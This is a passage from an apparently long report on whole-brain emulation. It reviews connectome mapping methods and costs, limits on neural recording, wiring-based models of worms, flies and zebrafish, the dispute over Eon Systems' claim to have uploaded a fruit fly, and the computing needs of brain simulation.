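A mistake can cut one neuron in two or join two neurons together, so people have to proofread the results. This took 33 person-years for the brain of a female fruit fly, or roughly half an hour per neuron. Mouse neurons are larger and more tangled. For a pyramidal cell, the main type of neuron in the cortex, proofreading just the nearby part of the axon takes about 40 hours. Some groups now pay for this work. Princeton University (2025) reports that Thomas Macrina, who worked on a large mouse map as a graduate student there, has founded Zetta AI, which aligns, traces and proofreads images for other laboratories.

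Google's PATHFINDER may remove much of this work. It generates many ways to join the fragments of neurons and uses a second network to identify which results look like real cells. In a 2025 test on high-quality images, it made proofreading 84 times faster, which would cut the time for the 40-hour axon to about half an hour. Januszewski and Jain report in *A connectomics milestone* (2026) that training on artificial neurons has since made PATHFINDER faster and more accurate, but that checking and labelling a fly brain still takes years of human effort.

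### Expansion, barcodes and X-rays

Electron microscopes show shapes very well but reveal little about which molecules are present. In expansion microscopy, researchers embed a thin section of tissue in a gel that swells in water and stretches the tissue evenly, usually by 4 to 16 times in each direction. An ordinary light microscope can then see details that were too small before, and fluorescent antibodies can show where chosen proteins are.

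In 2025, Tavakoli and colleagues showed with a method called LICONN that this works well enough to trace every neuron in a small block of mouse cortex. They expanded the tissue about sixteenfold and could distinguish details 20 nanometres apart sideways and 50 in depth. Their tracing was about as accurate as with electron microscopy. Imaging a thousandth of a cubic millimetre took 6.5 hours, so one such microscope would need about 370 years to image a whole mouse brain. A faster light microscope could shorten this considerably.

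Protein barcoding makes tracing errors less serious. In PRISM, a method from the research organisation E11 Bio, viruses carry the genes for 18 distinguishable proteins into living neurons, and each neuron gets its own combination. Two fragments with the same combination probably belong to the same cell, even if the tissue between them is damaged or missing. In about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse hippocampus, automatic tracing was eight times more accurate with barcodes than with a single colour.

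Eighteen proteins give at most 2¹⁸, or 262,144, combinations. In a human brain, about 330,000 neurons would share each one, so software would also have to use the fragments' positions. Getting the barcodes into the cells is harder. One of the better viruses reaches only 5 to 20% of brain cells when injected into the blood. The neurons also have to make the proteins while they are alive, so this form of barcoding can't help map the brain of someone who has already died.

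X-rays can pass through several millimetres of tissue, which would avoid most of the slicing. In 2023, Bosch and colleagues used them to see individual synapses in mouse tissue, at a resolution better than 40 nanometres. But the method needs a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays, and nobody has yet used it to scan a large volume quickly. An international project called SYNAPSE plans to scan a whole human brain at 300 nanometres, which is too coarse to show synapses. It has reached one cubic millimetre per minute, and at that speed a brain would take a little over two years.

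### How much of each brain is mapped

| Animal | Neurons | Most complete map | Synapses in the map | Share of the brain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 in the whole body | Whole nervous system | About 5,000, excluding links to muscles | All |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Brain and nerve cord, 166,000 neurons | 125 million | All |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged and traced, proofreading unfinished | No final count | Nearly all |
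| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex, 120,000 neurons | 523 million | 0.2% |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex, 16,000 neurons | 150 million | 0.0001% |

The first worm map, published in 1986, took 15 years. John White and his colleagues traced the neurons by hand on printed photographs and combined pieces from several worms. Researchers have since mapped about ten individuals. Up to half of the synaptic connections can differ, even between worms of the same age and sex. An emulation of a particular animal would therefore need a map of that animal.

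In 2024 FlyWire, a project in which scientists and trained volunteers proofread together, published a map of a female fly's brain with 139,255 neurons. A newer map of a male, published in *Cell* in September 2026, also covers the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* describes it as "seamless" because all of it comes from one fly. Januszewski and Jain, whose team at Google worked on it, call it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. A map of a female's brain and nerve cord came out shortly before the male one, so researchers can now compare the sexes and see how much individuals vary in the parts that both sexes share.

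A finished map of a vertebrate brain may be close. Januszewski and Jain describe a forthcoming dataset, made with Harvard, that covers the structure and molecular types of neurons across a whole larval zebrafish brain. Google has released a preliminary version of Fish Fire&Wire, which combines a wiring map of one fish's brain with recordings of its activity.

The mouse map comes from the MICrONS project, which took more than 150 scientists over seven years, according to NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception*. NIH BRAIN Initiative's *From the BRAIN Director* explains that the scientists first recorded about 76,000 cells in a mouse's visual cortex while the mouse watched video clips, then mapped the same tissue. Software found the map's 523 million synapses, and by January 2025 people had corrected only about 1,700 axons.

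A map of a cubic millimetre also cuts off many of the neurons that pass through it. In 2026, the Allen Institute's *Out of the blue* reported the longest brain cell ever measured in a mouse. Where an axon enters the block from outside, the map can't show which cell it belongs to.

Two projects are each trying to map ten cubic millimetres of mouse brain, a little over 2% of the whole. One, led by Harvard with a budget of $33 million, covers part of the hippocampus, which is important for memory. Changes in US government funding seem to have disrupted it in 2025, though the technical work appeared to continue. The other, led by the Allen Institute, follows a loop between the cortex and deeper regions. Many other brain atlases show only which regions send signals to each other. For example, a 2026 study in the Allen Institute's *Mapping the motor cortex* divides the mouse's main movement area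 into 16 parts by where they send signals, but doesn't show individual synapses.

The human sample came from a patient who had surgery for epilepsy. Zanichelli and colleagues put its share of the brain at 0.00007% in some places and 0.000001% in another. The sample measures 1.05 cubic millimetres and a brain measures 1,000 to 1,400 cubic centimetres, so the share is

1.05 mm³ ÷ (1,000,000 to 1,400,000 mm³) ≈ 0.000075% to 0.000105%

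The first figure is about right. The second is probably one millionth with a percent sign added by mistake. When the map came out, people had proofread only 104 of the sample's neurons, and each took more than 3.5 hours. Forrest Collman, who worked on MICrONS, told The New York Times (2025) that some of the barriers to mapping a mouse brain were starting to fall, but that the human brain "right now feels like outside the range of what is possible".

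### What a human map would cost

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. Both figures include every step from preparing the tissue to proofreading. Proofreading just the local axon of a mouse pyramidal cell costs about $400 in wages, and a laboratory that hires a company may pay up to $1,000.

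| Price per neuron | Basis | Cost for 86 billion neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $16,500 | Worm, all steps | $1.4 quadrillion |
| $1,000 | Mouse pyramidal cell, proofreading by a company | $86 trillion |
| $400 | Mouse pyramidal cell, wages for proofreading | $34 trillion |
| $100 | Larval zebrafish, all steps | $8.6 trillion |

The first total is roughly twelve times annual world economic output. The two mouse prices are probably too high for an average neuron, because pyramidal cells are among the hardest to trace. About three quarters of a mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are small and simple. This may be why a 2023 estimate put the cost of proofreading the whole mouse brain at more than $1 billion, which is only about $14 per neuron. At that price, proofreading a human brain would still cost $1.2 trillion.

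Better software should reduce these costs greatly, but it won't make the microscopes faster. Imaging a human brain at 200 million voxels per second would take about 1.7 billion hours of microscope time. An hour on an advanced machine costs at least $1,000, so the images alone would cost at least $1.7 trillion. Finishing within ten years would take around 19,000 machines running continuously, and a published estimate based on slower scanning is 30,000. For a human connectome to cost $1 billion, the price per neuron, including imaging, would have to fall to about one cent.

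### Storing the images

One cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ voxels that are 10 nanometres wide. At two bytes each, the images of a whole brain would take

Mouse: 500 mm³ × 10¹⁵ × 2 bytes = 10¹⁸ bytes, or 1 exabyte

H: (1 to 1.4 million mm³) × 10¹⁵ × 2 bytes = 2 to 2.8 × 10²¹ bytes, or 2 to 2.8 zettabytes

In the web version of their report, Zanichelli and colleagues give half as much for both species, which is the amount needed at one byte per voxel. The human sample supports figures of roughly this size, since its 1.4 petabytes of data would scale up to between 1.3 and 1.9 zettabytes for a whole brain.

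The human figure is between an eighth and a sixth of the world's estimated storage capacity in 2025. But Zanichelli and colleagues describe a compression method that shrinks such images by up to 128 times without making the tracing worse. That would reduce the images of a human brain to about 20 exabytes, which the largest technology companies could probably store. A list of the brain's connections would take only 2 to 16 petabytes, assuming 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses and 16 bytes for each to record which neurons it joins and how large it is. A record of every atom in the brain would take more than a million times as much storage as the uncompressed images.

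### Why recording lags behind

Nobody has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once while telling individual cells apart. The closest recordings cover about 80% of the neurons in larval zebrafish and about half of those in the worm.

Both results come from calcium imaging. Researchers give neurons a gene for a protein that glows when it binds calcium, which flows into a neuron when it fires. The glow fades slowly, and microscopes need time to scan a whole brain. A typical zebrafish recording captures about one image per second, but some of the fish's neurons can fire 40 to 50 times per second. Proteins that respond directly to voltage are fast enough to show single spikes, but they are much dimmer. The bright light they need damages cells, so recordings usually last only minutes. In 2023, Wang and colleagues used voltage imaging to record a quarter to a third of a zebrafish brain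 at 200 images per second, in a single fish.

Larval zebrafish are tiny and transparent, but mouse brain tissue scatters light so strongly that ordinary fluorescence microscopes can image only 0.2 to 0.3 millimetres deep. Microscopes that use infrared light, which scatters less, reach 0.6 to 0.8 millimetres, and the best reach about 1.3. A mouse brain is several millimetres deep and a human brain about 90. The largest mouse recordings sample about a million neurons near the surface, or 1.4% of the brain's total, twice per second.

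Speed also limits these microscopes, which move a laser from point to point. To check each of a mouse's 70 million neurons 200 times a second, one beam would have to make 14 billion visits per second. That leaves 0.07 nanoseconds for each visit, but a fluorescent molecule takes a few nanoseconds to give off its light. More beams would help, but they would also heat the brain.

Electrodes can record single spikes at any depth, but only from nearby cells. During surgery on human patients, a thin silicon probe called Neuropixels has recorded about 100 neurons at once. Covering the brain's 86 billion neurons at 100 per probe would take 860 million probes, and inserting them would destroy the brain. Functional MRI scans the whole brain from outside the head, but it measures slow changes in blood oxygen, usually averaged over tens of thousands of neurons or more.

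None of these limits applies to mapping. Fixed tissue doesn't move or suffer heat damage the way living cells do, and researchers can divide it among thousands of microscopes and take years to image it. Because recording does face these limits, Zanichelli and colleagues expect that complete recordings of a human brain at the level of single neurons will stay permanently out of reach. That may be too strong, since someone may invent a very different kind of sensor. One proposal, neural dust, would scatter tiny implants through the brain and read them by ultrasound, but researchers have so far tested it only in the nerves and muscles of rodents.

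Recording every neuron wouldn't be enough to build an emulation, because neurons with different properties can produce the same pattern of activity. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to change the activity of some neurons and watch how the others respond. In optogenetics, they do this by adding light-sensitive proteins to chosen neurons and switching those neurons on or off with light. The technique isn't currently possible in people, because it requires changing the genes of brain cells and getting light deep into the brain.

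### What the wiring leaves out

Much of what determines how neurons behave is missing from a standard connectome. Researchers can now measure some of it in the same tissue.

| Missing information | Why it matters | What researchers can measure in mapped tissue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neurotransmitters | They largely decide whether a neuron excites or inhibits others | Software has identified the main one for most fly neurons |
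| Receptor types | The same neurotransmitter can affect two cells differently | Antibodies can mark some types in small expanded samples |
| Ion channels | They determine when and how a neuron fires | Antibodies could mark some types, but nobody has mapped them across a mammal's brain |
| Gap junctions | They pass electrical signals directly between cells | Electron microscopes often miss them, but antibodies can mark some |
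| Neuromodulators | They alter whole circuits for seconds to hours | Antibodies can mark some of the molecules involved, but not when cells release them |
| Glia (non-neuronal brain cells) | They support neurons and influence their signals | Their shapes are visible, but their activity is not |
| Synaptic strengths | They set how much one spike affects the next cell | Size and receptors allow an estimate |

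Expansion microscopy has made the most progress here. In 2024, Kang and colleagues marked more than 20 proteins in one piece of mouse brain by staining, imaging and washing it repeatedly. They could align the images from each round to within 25 to 39 nanometres, well below the width of a synapse. With LICONN, Tavakoli and colleagues marked proteins on both sides of the synapse, which let them tell excitatory from inhibitory synapses. They also trained software to predict the locations of some of these proteins from the tissue's structure alone. If such predictions prove reliable for more proteins, researchers could stain a few small samples thoroughly and estimate where the proteins are in the rest of the tissue.

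Neuromodulators are harder to measure because their effects depend on when and where cells release them. Researchers have sensors that work in living animals for only about 12 to 15 of these substances, while a mouse's brain contains hundreds of small signalling proteins called peptides. A map made after death also can't show how synapses change as the animal learns.

Synaptic strength may matter most for copying a particular person's memories. Larger synapses tend to be stronger, but size is only a rough guide. Zanichelli and colleagues propose measuring signals between neurons in a living mouse and then mapping the receptors at the same synapses to find out which molecules predict strength. A reliable rule would let researchers estimate strengths in brains too large to record. They could test it first on worms, flies and fish, where they can compare a model's predictions with the living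 animal.

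## Tests on worms, flies and fish whose wiring is known

Biologists published a wiring map of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, but nobody has yet faithfully emulated the animal. It is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons by the usual count. Zanichelli and colleagues note that consumer hardware can easily run a simulation of that size, so computing power isn't the obstacle. The map shows which neurons connect, but not how they affect each other.

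### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how well the wiring predicts the worm's brain activity. They bred worms whose neurons respond to light and glow when active. They held each worm still under a microscope, activated one neuron every 30 seconds, and recorded which others responded. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%, the second neuron responded to the first consistently enough to pass a strict statistical test.

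Some results matched the wiring map. Neurons were more likely to affect each other if they were directly connected, and less likely the more steps a signal had to take. But many directly connected pairs showed no effect, and some neurons responded strongly to others that had almost no route to them.

A signal can travel by many routes at once, so the team also built a simulation that took all of them into account. It used synapse counts as the strengths of connections and gene activity to guess which were excitatory. They scored its predictions with a standard measure:

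R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that predicts the average response for every pair scores 0. The wiring-based simulation scored below 0. The team then used a computer to find the best strength and sign for every connection on the map, without adding connections. The score improved but was still poor, so bad guesses about the synapses were probably not the only problem.

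Part of the explanation is that neurons also communicate without synapses. They release peptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with a matching receptor. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that had trouble releasing peptides and some similar chemicals. The mutants' responses fitted the wiring somewhat better. In 53 pairs of neurons, the mutants lacked a signal that normal worms had.

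A neuron called RID shows the effect clearly. It has few outgoing connections, all of them weak, and going by the wiring, three particular types of neuron should not respond to it. In normal worms all three responded strongly, but in the mutants the responses shrank or disappeared. Some of these signals took less than a second, although biologists used to think of peptides mainly as slow influences on a neuron's general state. Peptides can also reverse the apparent sign of a connection. One temperature-sensing neuron has the chemistry to inhibit its neighbour but excites it because it also releases a peptide.

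The measured responses were also better than the wiring at predicting which neurons are active together when nobody is stimulating them. Synapse counts predicted this poorly, and the wiring-based simulation did only somewhat better.

The experiment has weaknesses. The modified worms crawl at less than a fifth of the normal speed, so their brains may not work quite normally. The simulation's assumptions about timing could be wrong, but even then the connected pairs that showed no effect would be a problem for the wiring map. Peptides may also matter less in large brains because they take longer to spread.

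### What worm models can do

OpenWorm, an open-source project that began in 2011, combines models of the worm's neurons, muscles and body into a virtual worm that can crawl. In the version its developers described in 2018, signals went from the neurons to the body but not back, so the virtual worm couldn't respond to its surroundings. Biologists had directly measured only a few of the real worm's ion channels, and the developers estimated many of the others from related channels in other species.

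BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, adds the missing feedback. It simulates 136 neurons, including their branches and 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a soft body with 96 muscles. The virtual worm zigzags toward an attractive chemical, much as real worms do. Removing the neurons' branches or connections disrupted its forward movement.

Zhao and colleagues checked the neuron models in their worm simulation, BAAIWorm, against electrical recordings from five neurons and assigned values to the rest based on their similarity to those five. They then adjusted the synapses until the correlations between neurons' activity matched those in real worms. Since different synapses can produce the same activity, this match doesn't show that the model works the way the worm does. BAAIWorm covers less than half of the worm's neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues know of no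 worm simulation that includes peptides.

Other researchers leave out the wiring. In 2024, Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the neurons would do next. The predictions were good for about 20 steps, or 14 seconds. If predictions kept improving with more data along the same trend, predicting two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

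Researchers test newer models against the atlas. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a simulation of a core group of neurons involved in crawling forwards and backwards. The researchers stimulated the simulated neurons one at a time to produce a map they could compare with the atlas. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) used a wiring-based simulation to find groups of neurons that tend to act together. The groups differed from those in the atlas, partly because the simulation leaves out signals that travel outside synapses, though the two studies also covered different sets of neurons.

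### A model of the whole fly brain

A fruit fly has more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm, but a wiring-based model has predicted parts of its behaviour much better. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire map as point neurons. Each neuron i has a voltage v and an input g, which change as follows:

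dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − (vᵢ − V_rest)) / T

dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / τ

The first equation pulls the voltage back towards its resting value V_rest, −52 millivolts, over about T = 20 milliseconds, unless input pushes it away. The second makes the input fade over about τ = 5 milliseconds. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. Shortly after a neuron j fires, every neuron i that it connects to receives a jump in its input:

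gᵢ → gᵢ + (number of synapses from j to i) × (+1 or −1) × 0.275 mV

According to these equations, about 160 excitatory synapses have to deliver a spike at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire.

The plus or minus sign depends on the sending neuron's neurotransmitter, which software had predicted from the microscope images. Acetylcholine counts as excitatory, and GABA and glutamate as inhibitory. The 7% of neurons that use dopamine, serotonin or octopamine also count as excitatory, although these chemicals often have slower and more complicated effects. The team took nearly all the other numbers from earlier research. They tuned only the 0.275 millivolts, so that the fly's sugar-sensing neurons would strongly activate MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

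The model has no training and no goal. Researchers make chosen sensory neurons fire, let the activity spread, and see which other neurons respond.

### Which predictions held

Earlier experiments had found ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis. The model correctly predicted that all ten respond to sugar and that eight can activate MN9. It identified only three of the five that experiments had shown to be necessary for the fly to extend its proboscis.

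Shiu and colleagues also made new predictions and tested them in living flies. Previous work had suggested that one group of taste neurons, Ir94e, attracts flies to mildly salty food. The model correctly predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from eating something very sweet.

Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the fly's antenna connect to the same neuron in the grooming circuit, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate this neuron, and imaging in real flies showed the same result. Synapse counts alone would not have revealed this difference. Three inhibitory neurons seem to cancel the second group's signal, but the team hadn't yet tested that explanation in flies.

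Of the 164 predictions the team could check, 91% agreed with experiments. That result is less impressive than it sounds because of the largest set of tests, in which the team used light to activate 106 types of neuron one at a time and watched whether the fly extended its proboscis.

| Model's prediction | Fly extended its proboscis | Fly did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would extend | 10 | 1 |
| Would not extend | 4 | 91 |

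The model was right in 101 cases, or 95%. But most types of neuron have nothing to do with the proboscis, so a model that always predicted "no" would have been right in 92 cases, or 87%. Shiu and colleagues also report an accuracy of 84% without these tests. That is still good for a model with one tuned number. Ten of its eleven "yes" predictions were correct, which is more impressive than either percentage.

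The model missed a neuron type called Phantom, which probably works by silencing a neuron that normally holds feeding back. It may have missed Phantom because its simulated neurons never fire unless excited, so inhibiting a quiet one has no effect. The model also failed to predict that a type called Usnea is needed for feeding. When the team blocked a gene that Usnea neurons use to make peptides, flies behaved much as if Usnea had been silenced, so the missing signal was probably a peptide, as in the worm.

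### "We've uploaded a fruit fly"

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae, and then ate. A display beside the fly showed flickering brain activity. A couple of days later, on 8 March, the company's chief executive made the video famous with a post that called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy" (Andregg, 2026, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*).

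Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which came out two days after that, explains what the company had connected. The brain was Shiu's model, and Shiu himself worked on the project. The body was NeuroMechFly, a published physical simulation of a fly with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds the two exchanged information:

- Virtual sugar activated the brain model's taste neurons, and virtual dust activated touch neurons in the antennae.
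- The brain model ran for 15 milliseconds.
- The program read the activity of a few neurons that normally carry commands out of the brain. One type set the walking speed, two set the direction, another started grooming, and MN9 started feeding.
- Separate control programs, which had learned to imitate real flies, turned these commands into movements of the legs and body.

Eon Systems also added a model of the fly's visual system that Lappalainen and colleagues published in 2024. Unlike Shiu's model, this one combines wiring with training. Its developers adjusted hundreds of numbers until it could detect motion. Eon's post describes the visual model's contribution to the demonstration as "decorative" because it barely affected what the fly did.

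The 91% figure almost certainly comes from Shiu's 164 predictions, because Andregg cites that work and neither of Eon's accounts reports a test comparing the virtual fly's behaviour with a real fly's. If so, the figure mostly measures how well a brain model without a body predicts whether activating particular neurons affects a feeding or grooming circuit. The launch text reposted in Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload* instead lists the accuracy of Shiu's model at predicting motor behaviour as 95%, which matches the result of the 106 proboscis tests alone.

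Andregg wrote that the fly needed "only 4 things": the connections, their strengths, their signs and the simple neuron model. That list leaves out the control programs that produced the walking, and the links between brain and body, which Eon chose partly by hand. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* contrasted the project with others that use machine learning instead of brain data, although the leg movements in the video came from machine learning.

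### The objections and Eon's replies

Ken Hayworth, a neuroscientist who works on brain mapping, called the video misleading. He considered the fly connectome a significant milestone towards understanding how a fly's neurons produce its behaviour, but thought such an understanding was still some way off.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026), by the neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, makes the case in more detail. In a real fly, roughly 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn a command such as "walk forward" into coordinated steps, and Eon's fly has none of them. Because its body can already walk, groom and feed, almost any signal that starts the right program at the right time will produce lifelike behavior. Zeleznikow-Johnston suggests that the video would look much the same if a short list of rules replaced the entire brain model: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar,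 and otherwise walk.

In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, argues that the body's control programs can turn even a badly timed signal into a proper step, so a viewer can't tell whether the brain model sent the right signal. A random signal, or a model of a different animal's brain, might also produce movement that looked like a fly's. The foundation wants tests of what happens inside the model. For example, flies keep track of which way they are facing with a ring of neurons, and a patch of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns. An emulation should show the same pattern.

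Eon could test how much the brain model contributes by running the same body with a rule-based script, then with scrambled wiring, and measuring whether the simulated fly behaves any less like a real one. Neither of its accounts reports such a comparison.

The model is also limited in how it handles learning. Its connection strengths never change, and Andregg acknowledged that the simulated fly "cannot form long-term memories". The Carboncopies Foundation also asks whether an upload carries the memories of the individual animal. The FlyWire map came from one fly, but nobody has shown that the model retains anything that fly had learned.

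In its technical post, Eon Systems conceded most of the factual points. It said hunger, hormones and learning were largely missing, that the brain controlled the body through far fewer channels than in a real fly, and that the results did not prove that structure alone can reproduce a fly's whole range of behaviour. It compared its approach to predicting a car's movements from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. Andregg had already called the missing motor neurons a real limitation of the FlyWire map and said Eon planned to scan a brain and body together.

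Andregg afterwards defended the word "upload", telling The Verge that he didn't think of uploading "as a binary concept" and that there were different levels of it. Zeleznikow-Johnston replied that on this view Shiu's model was already a partial upload before Eon gave it a body, and so is any model that uses anatomical data. Andregg's post thanks several well-known advisers, including Anders Sandberg, co-author of *Whole Brain Emulation*. The launch text, apparently by Eon's co-founder and adviser Alex Wissner-Gross, says the brain's "own circuit dynamics" drove the behaviours. That is a fair description of what triggered grooming or feeding, but not of what produced the movements themselves.

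The critics are right about the word. Connecting the two models was useful, but the video adds almost no evidence about the brain model beyond what Shiu and colleagues had already published.

Researchers have started to fill the largest gap. In 2025, Pugliese and colleagues simulated nerve cord wiring and identified a circuit that could generate the rhythm of walking. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) uses the wiring of both the brain and the cord.

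### Is the fly model an emulation?

Zanichelli and colleagues' seven scales give a more precise answer than the argument over "upload". Shiu helped write the scales, so they are unlikely to be biased against his model.

| Scale | Shiu's fly brain model | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wiring | Measured connections between individual neurons, without gap junctions | Close to the most detailed |
| Coverage | 127,400 of about 139,000 brain neurons, but no nerve cord | Whole brain |
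| Cell types | Excitatory or inhibitory, otherwise identical | Just above pure simulation |
| Plasticity | None | Pure simulation |
| Neuron model | Point neurons | Intermediate |
| Neuromodulation | None | Pure simulation |
| Time | Fine enough for single spikes | Intermediate |

The model does very well on the features that a wiring map supplies and badly on most of the others. It lacks plasticity and neuromodulation, so it is hard to call it even a minimal emulation. Eon's version adds a body, but this doesn't change any of the grades because the body's controllers don't copy a fly's nervous system.

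### Zebrafish

Most models of the larval zebrafish rely on recordings of its brain activity, because nobody has finished proofreading a map of its wiring.

In 2024, Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses in a small part of the fish brainstem that holds the eyes steady. From the wiring of one fish, they built a very simple model in which each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of the activity of the neurons connected to it. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in recordings from 20 other fish.

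Another model, simZFish, reproduces a reflex that stops fish from drifting downstream. When the scene below a fish appears to move, the fish swims to keep up with it. The model's developers based its neural network on recordings of activity and behaviour, not on a connectome, and gave it a virtual body with seven segments. They also built a robot that held its position in flowing water using only its cameras.

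*ZAPBench* (2025), by Lueckmann and colleagues, is a public benchmark for comparing methods of predicting activity across the whole brain. It contains two hours of recordings from more than 70,000 neurons in one fish as it saw moving patterns, flashes and other scenes. Programs receive a stretch of activity and predict what comes next. The best early results came from a neural network that worked directly on the three-dimensional video, without separating it into individual neurons. It did better than the other methods when given only a short stretch of activity, and about as well when given a longer one. Training it on two additional fish didn't help.

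None of these programs used the fish's wiring, because the map of that fish wasn't ready. As a substitute, one model in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) learned from the recordings how neurons seem to influence each other. It was competitive with methods that use each neuron's activity separately, but it didn't beat the video network.

However, a model can predict neural activity well without capturing the right mechanism. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) tested this on a simulated zebrafish, where the researchers knew the true mechanism and could check whether a model had found it. Models that could use any pattern in the data tended to find statistical shortcuts and recovered the mechanism poorly. Including the wiring diagram in the fitting process helped to infer the real mechanisms from the recorded activity. In Sandberg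 and Bostrom's terms, the wiring helped bring a simulation closer to an emulation. The next step is to repeat the test on a living fish, which Google's preliminary Fish Fire&Wire data may make possible.

### How much the wiring explains

So far, models built from wiring with almost no tuning have explained a few reflexes and parts of others. In flies, these include extending the proboscis, cleaning the antennae and, in work by Sapkal and colleagues, stopping while walking. These are a small share of what flies do. Automated analysis of their posture distinguishes more than 100 behavioural states, excluding most social behaviour.

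Even some of the apparent successes may depend on how researchers tuned their models. To show that wiring matters, they often compare a model with a version whose connections they have shuffled. When Shiu and colleagues did this for the response to sugar, MN9 fired in every run with the real wiring but in only 1 run out of 100 with shuffled connection strengths. However, they had set the strength of a synapse so that this same circuit worked with the real wiring, and the shuffled versions had to use the same setting.

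In *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, Liu (2026) measured how much this kind of choice can matter. In three fly circuits, he varied the properties that a connectome doesn't specify, such as how easily neurons fire. He then compared the real wiring with altered versions in three ways: with settings tuned for the real wiring, with settings tuned separately for each version, and with settings limited to those that fit independent measurements.

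Some results held up in every test. The fly's internal compass needs its real wiring to track direction. Flies also have separate dopamine neurons for reward and punishment, and keeping them separate improved learning in 88% of the settings where the model could learn well.

In the part of the brain where flies learn about smells, the real output wiring outperformed a shuffled version by 9 percentage points under both of the first two methods, but did 9 points worse once the settings had to fit the measurements. The difference came from one number, the share of active cells that belong to a particular type. Imaging suggests this share is about 44%, and at that value the model with the real wiring couldn't learn at all. Since real flies do learn, Liu concludes that the model is missing something.

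This makes the tests on living flies more valuable than the shuffling. Shiu and colleagues couldn't have learned that Ir94e neurons suppress feeding by tuning the model on sugar.

The experiments also suggest that whether a synapse excites or inhibits matters much more to the fly model's accuracy than its exact strength. Raising or lowering the strength of all synapses by 30% left accuracy at 85 to 88%, provided the team adjusted the sensory input to compensate. Because this scaled every synapse together, it is weak evidence about the effect of errors in individual synapses, which may be where memories are stored. When the team treated glutamate as excitatory instead of inhibitory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding, and the rate of false alarms in the 106 proboscis tests rose from 1% to 16%.

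The evidence is strongest for peptides, because blocking their release changed how signals travel in living worms and interfering with them changed how flies feed. Neurons' background firing probably matters too, since the fly model fails on circuits that work by silencing an active neuron. All of these details fall within levels 4 to 6 on Sandberg and Bostrom's scale, the range their workshop favoured. No failure so far has suggested that individual atoms matter, but models this simple would be unlikely to show it if they did.

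An atlas like the worm's would show which details a fly model needs. A fly's brain has about 20 billion pairs of neurons to test, counting each direction separately, which is far too many to stimulate one by one. In 2024, Pospisil and colleagues proposed measuring only the directly connected pairs, about 2 million or 0.01% of the total, and assuming that the rest have no direct effect on each other. That assumption may be wrong, because some worm neurons use peptide signals to strongly affect others without any direct connection.

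## Computing needs and results of mouse-scale and human-scale brain simulations

A mouse brain has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly's, and a human brain has about 1,200 times as many as a mouse's. Computing power hardly limits models of worm and fly brains, but it starts to limit models of mouse and human brains. Researchers have nevertheless run networks with as many model neurons as a human brain has neurons.

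### Counting the operations

Researchers estimate how fast a computer has to be by multiplying the number of neurons and synapses by the operations each takes. A point neuron like those in the fly model takes 4 to 40 FLOP per simulated millisecond, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

A model with ion channels takes much more. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out the standard equations in 1952 from the giant axon of a squid. The voltage V changes as

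C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

where C is the membrane's capacity to store charge and I is the input current. The other terms are the currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and leaks. Each g is the most current those channels can carry per volt, and each E is the voltage at which their current stops. The variables m, h and n describe how far the channels have opened, and each has its own equation. Solving all this takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand FLOP per millisecond.

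Voltage also varies from one part of a neuron to another. Modellers therefore divide the cell into compartments, give each one its own copy of the equations, and let current flow between neighbouring compartments. Some models have thousands of compartments per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues use five for a moderately complex case, which is probably enough to capture the main interactions between the dendrites and the cell body.

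Synapses usually account for most of the computation. A program can update every synapse at each time step, typically every 0.1 milliseconds, or update a synapse only when a spike arrives, which is called event-driven simulation. Neurons in the rodent cortex fire about four times per second on average, so event-driven simulation needs 2,500 times fewer updates.

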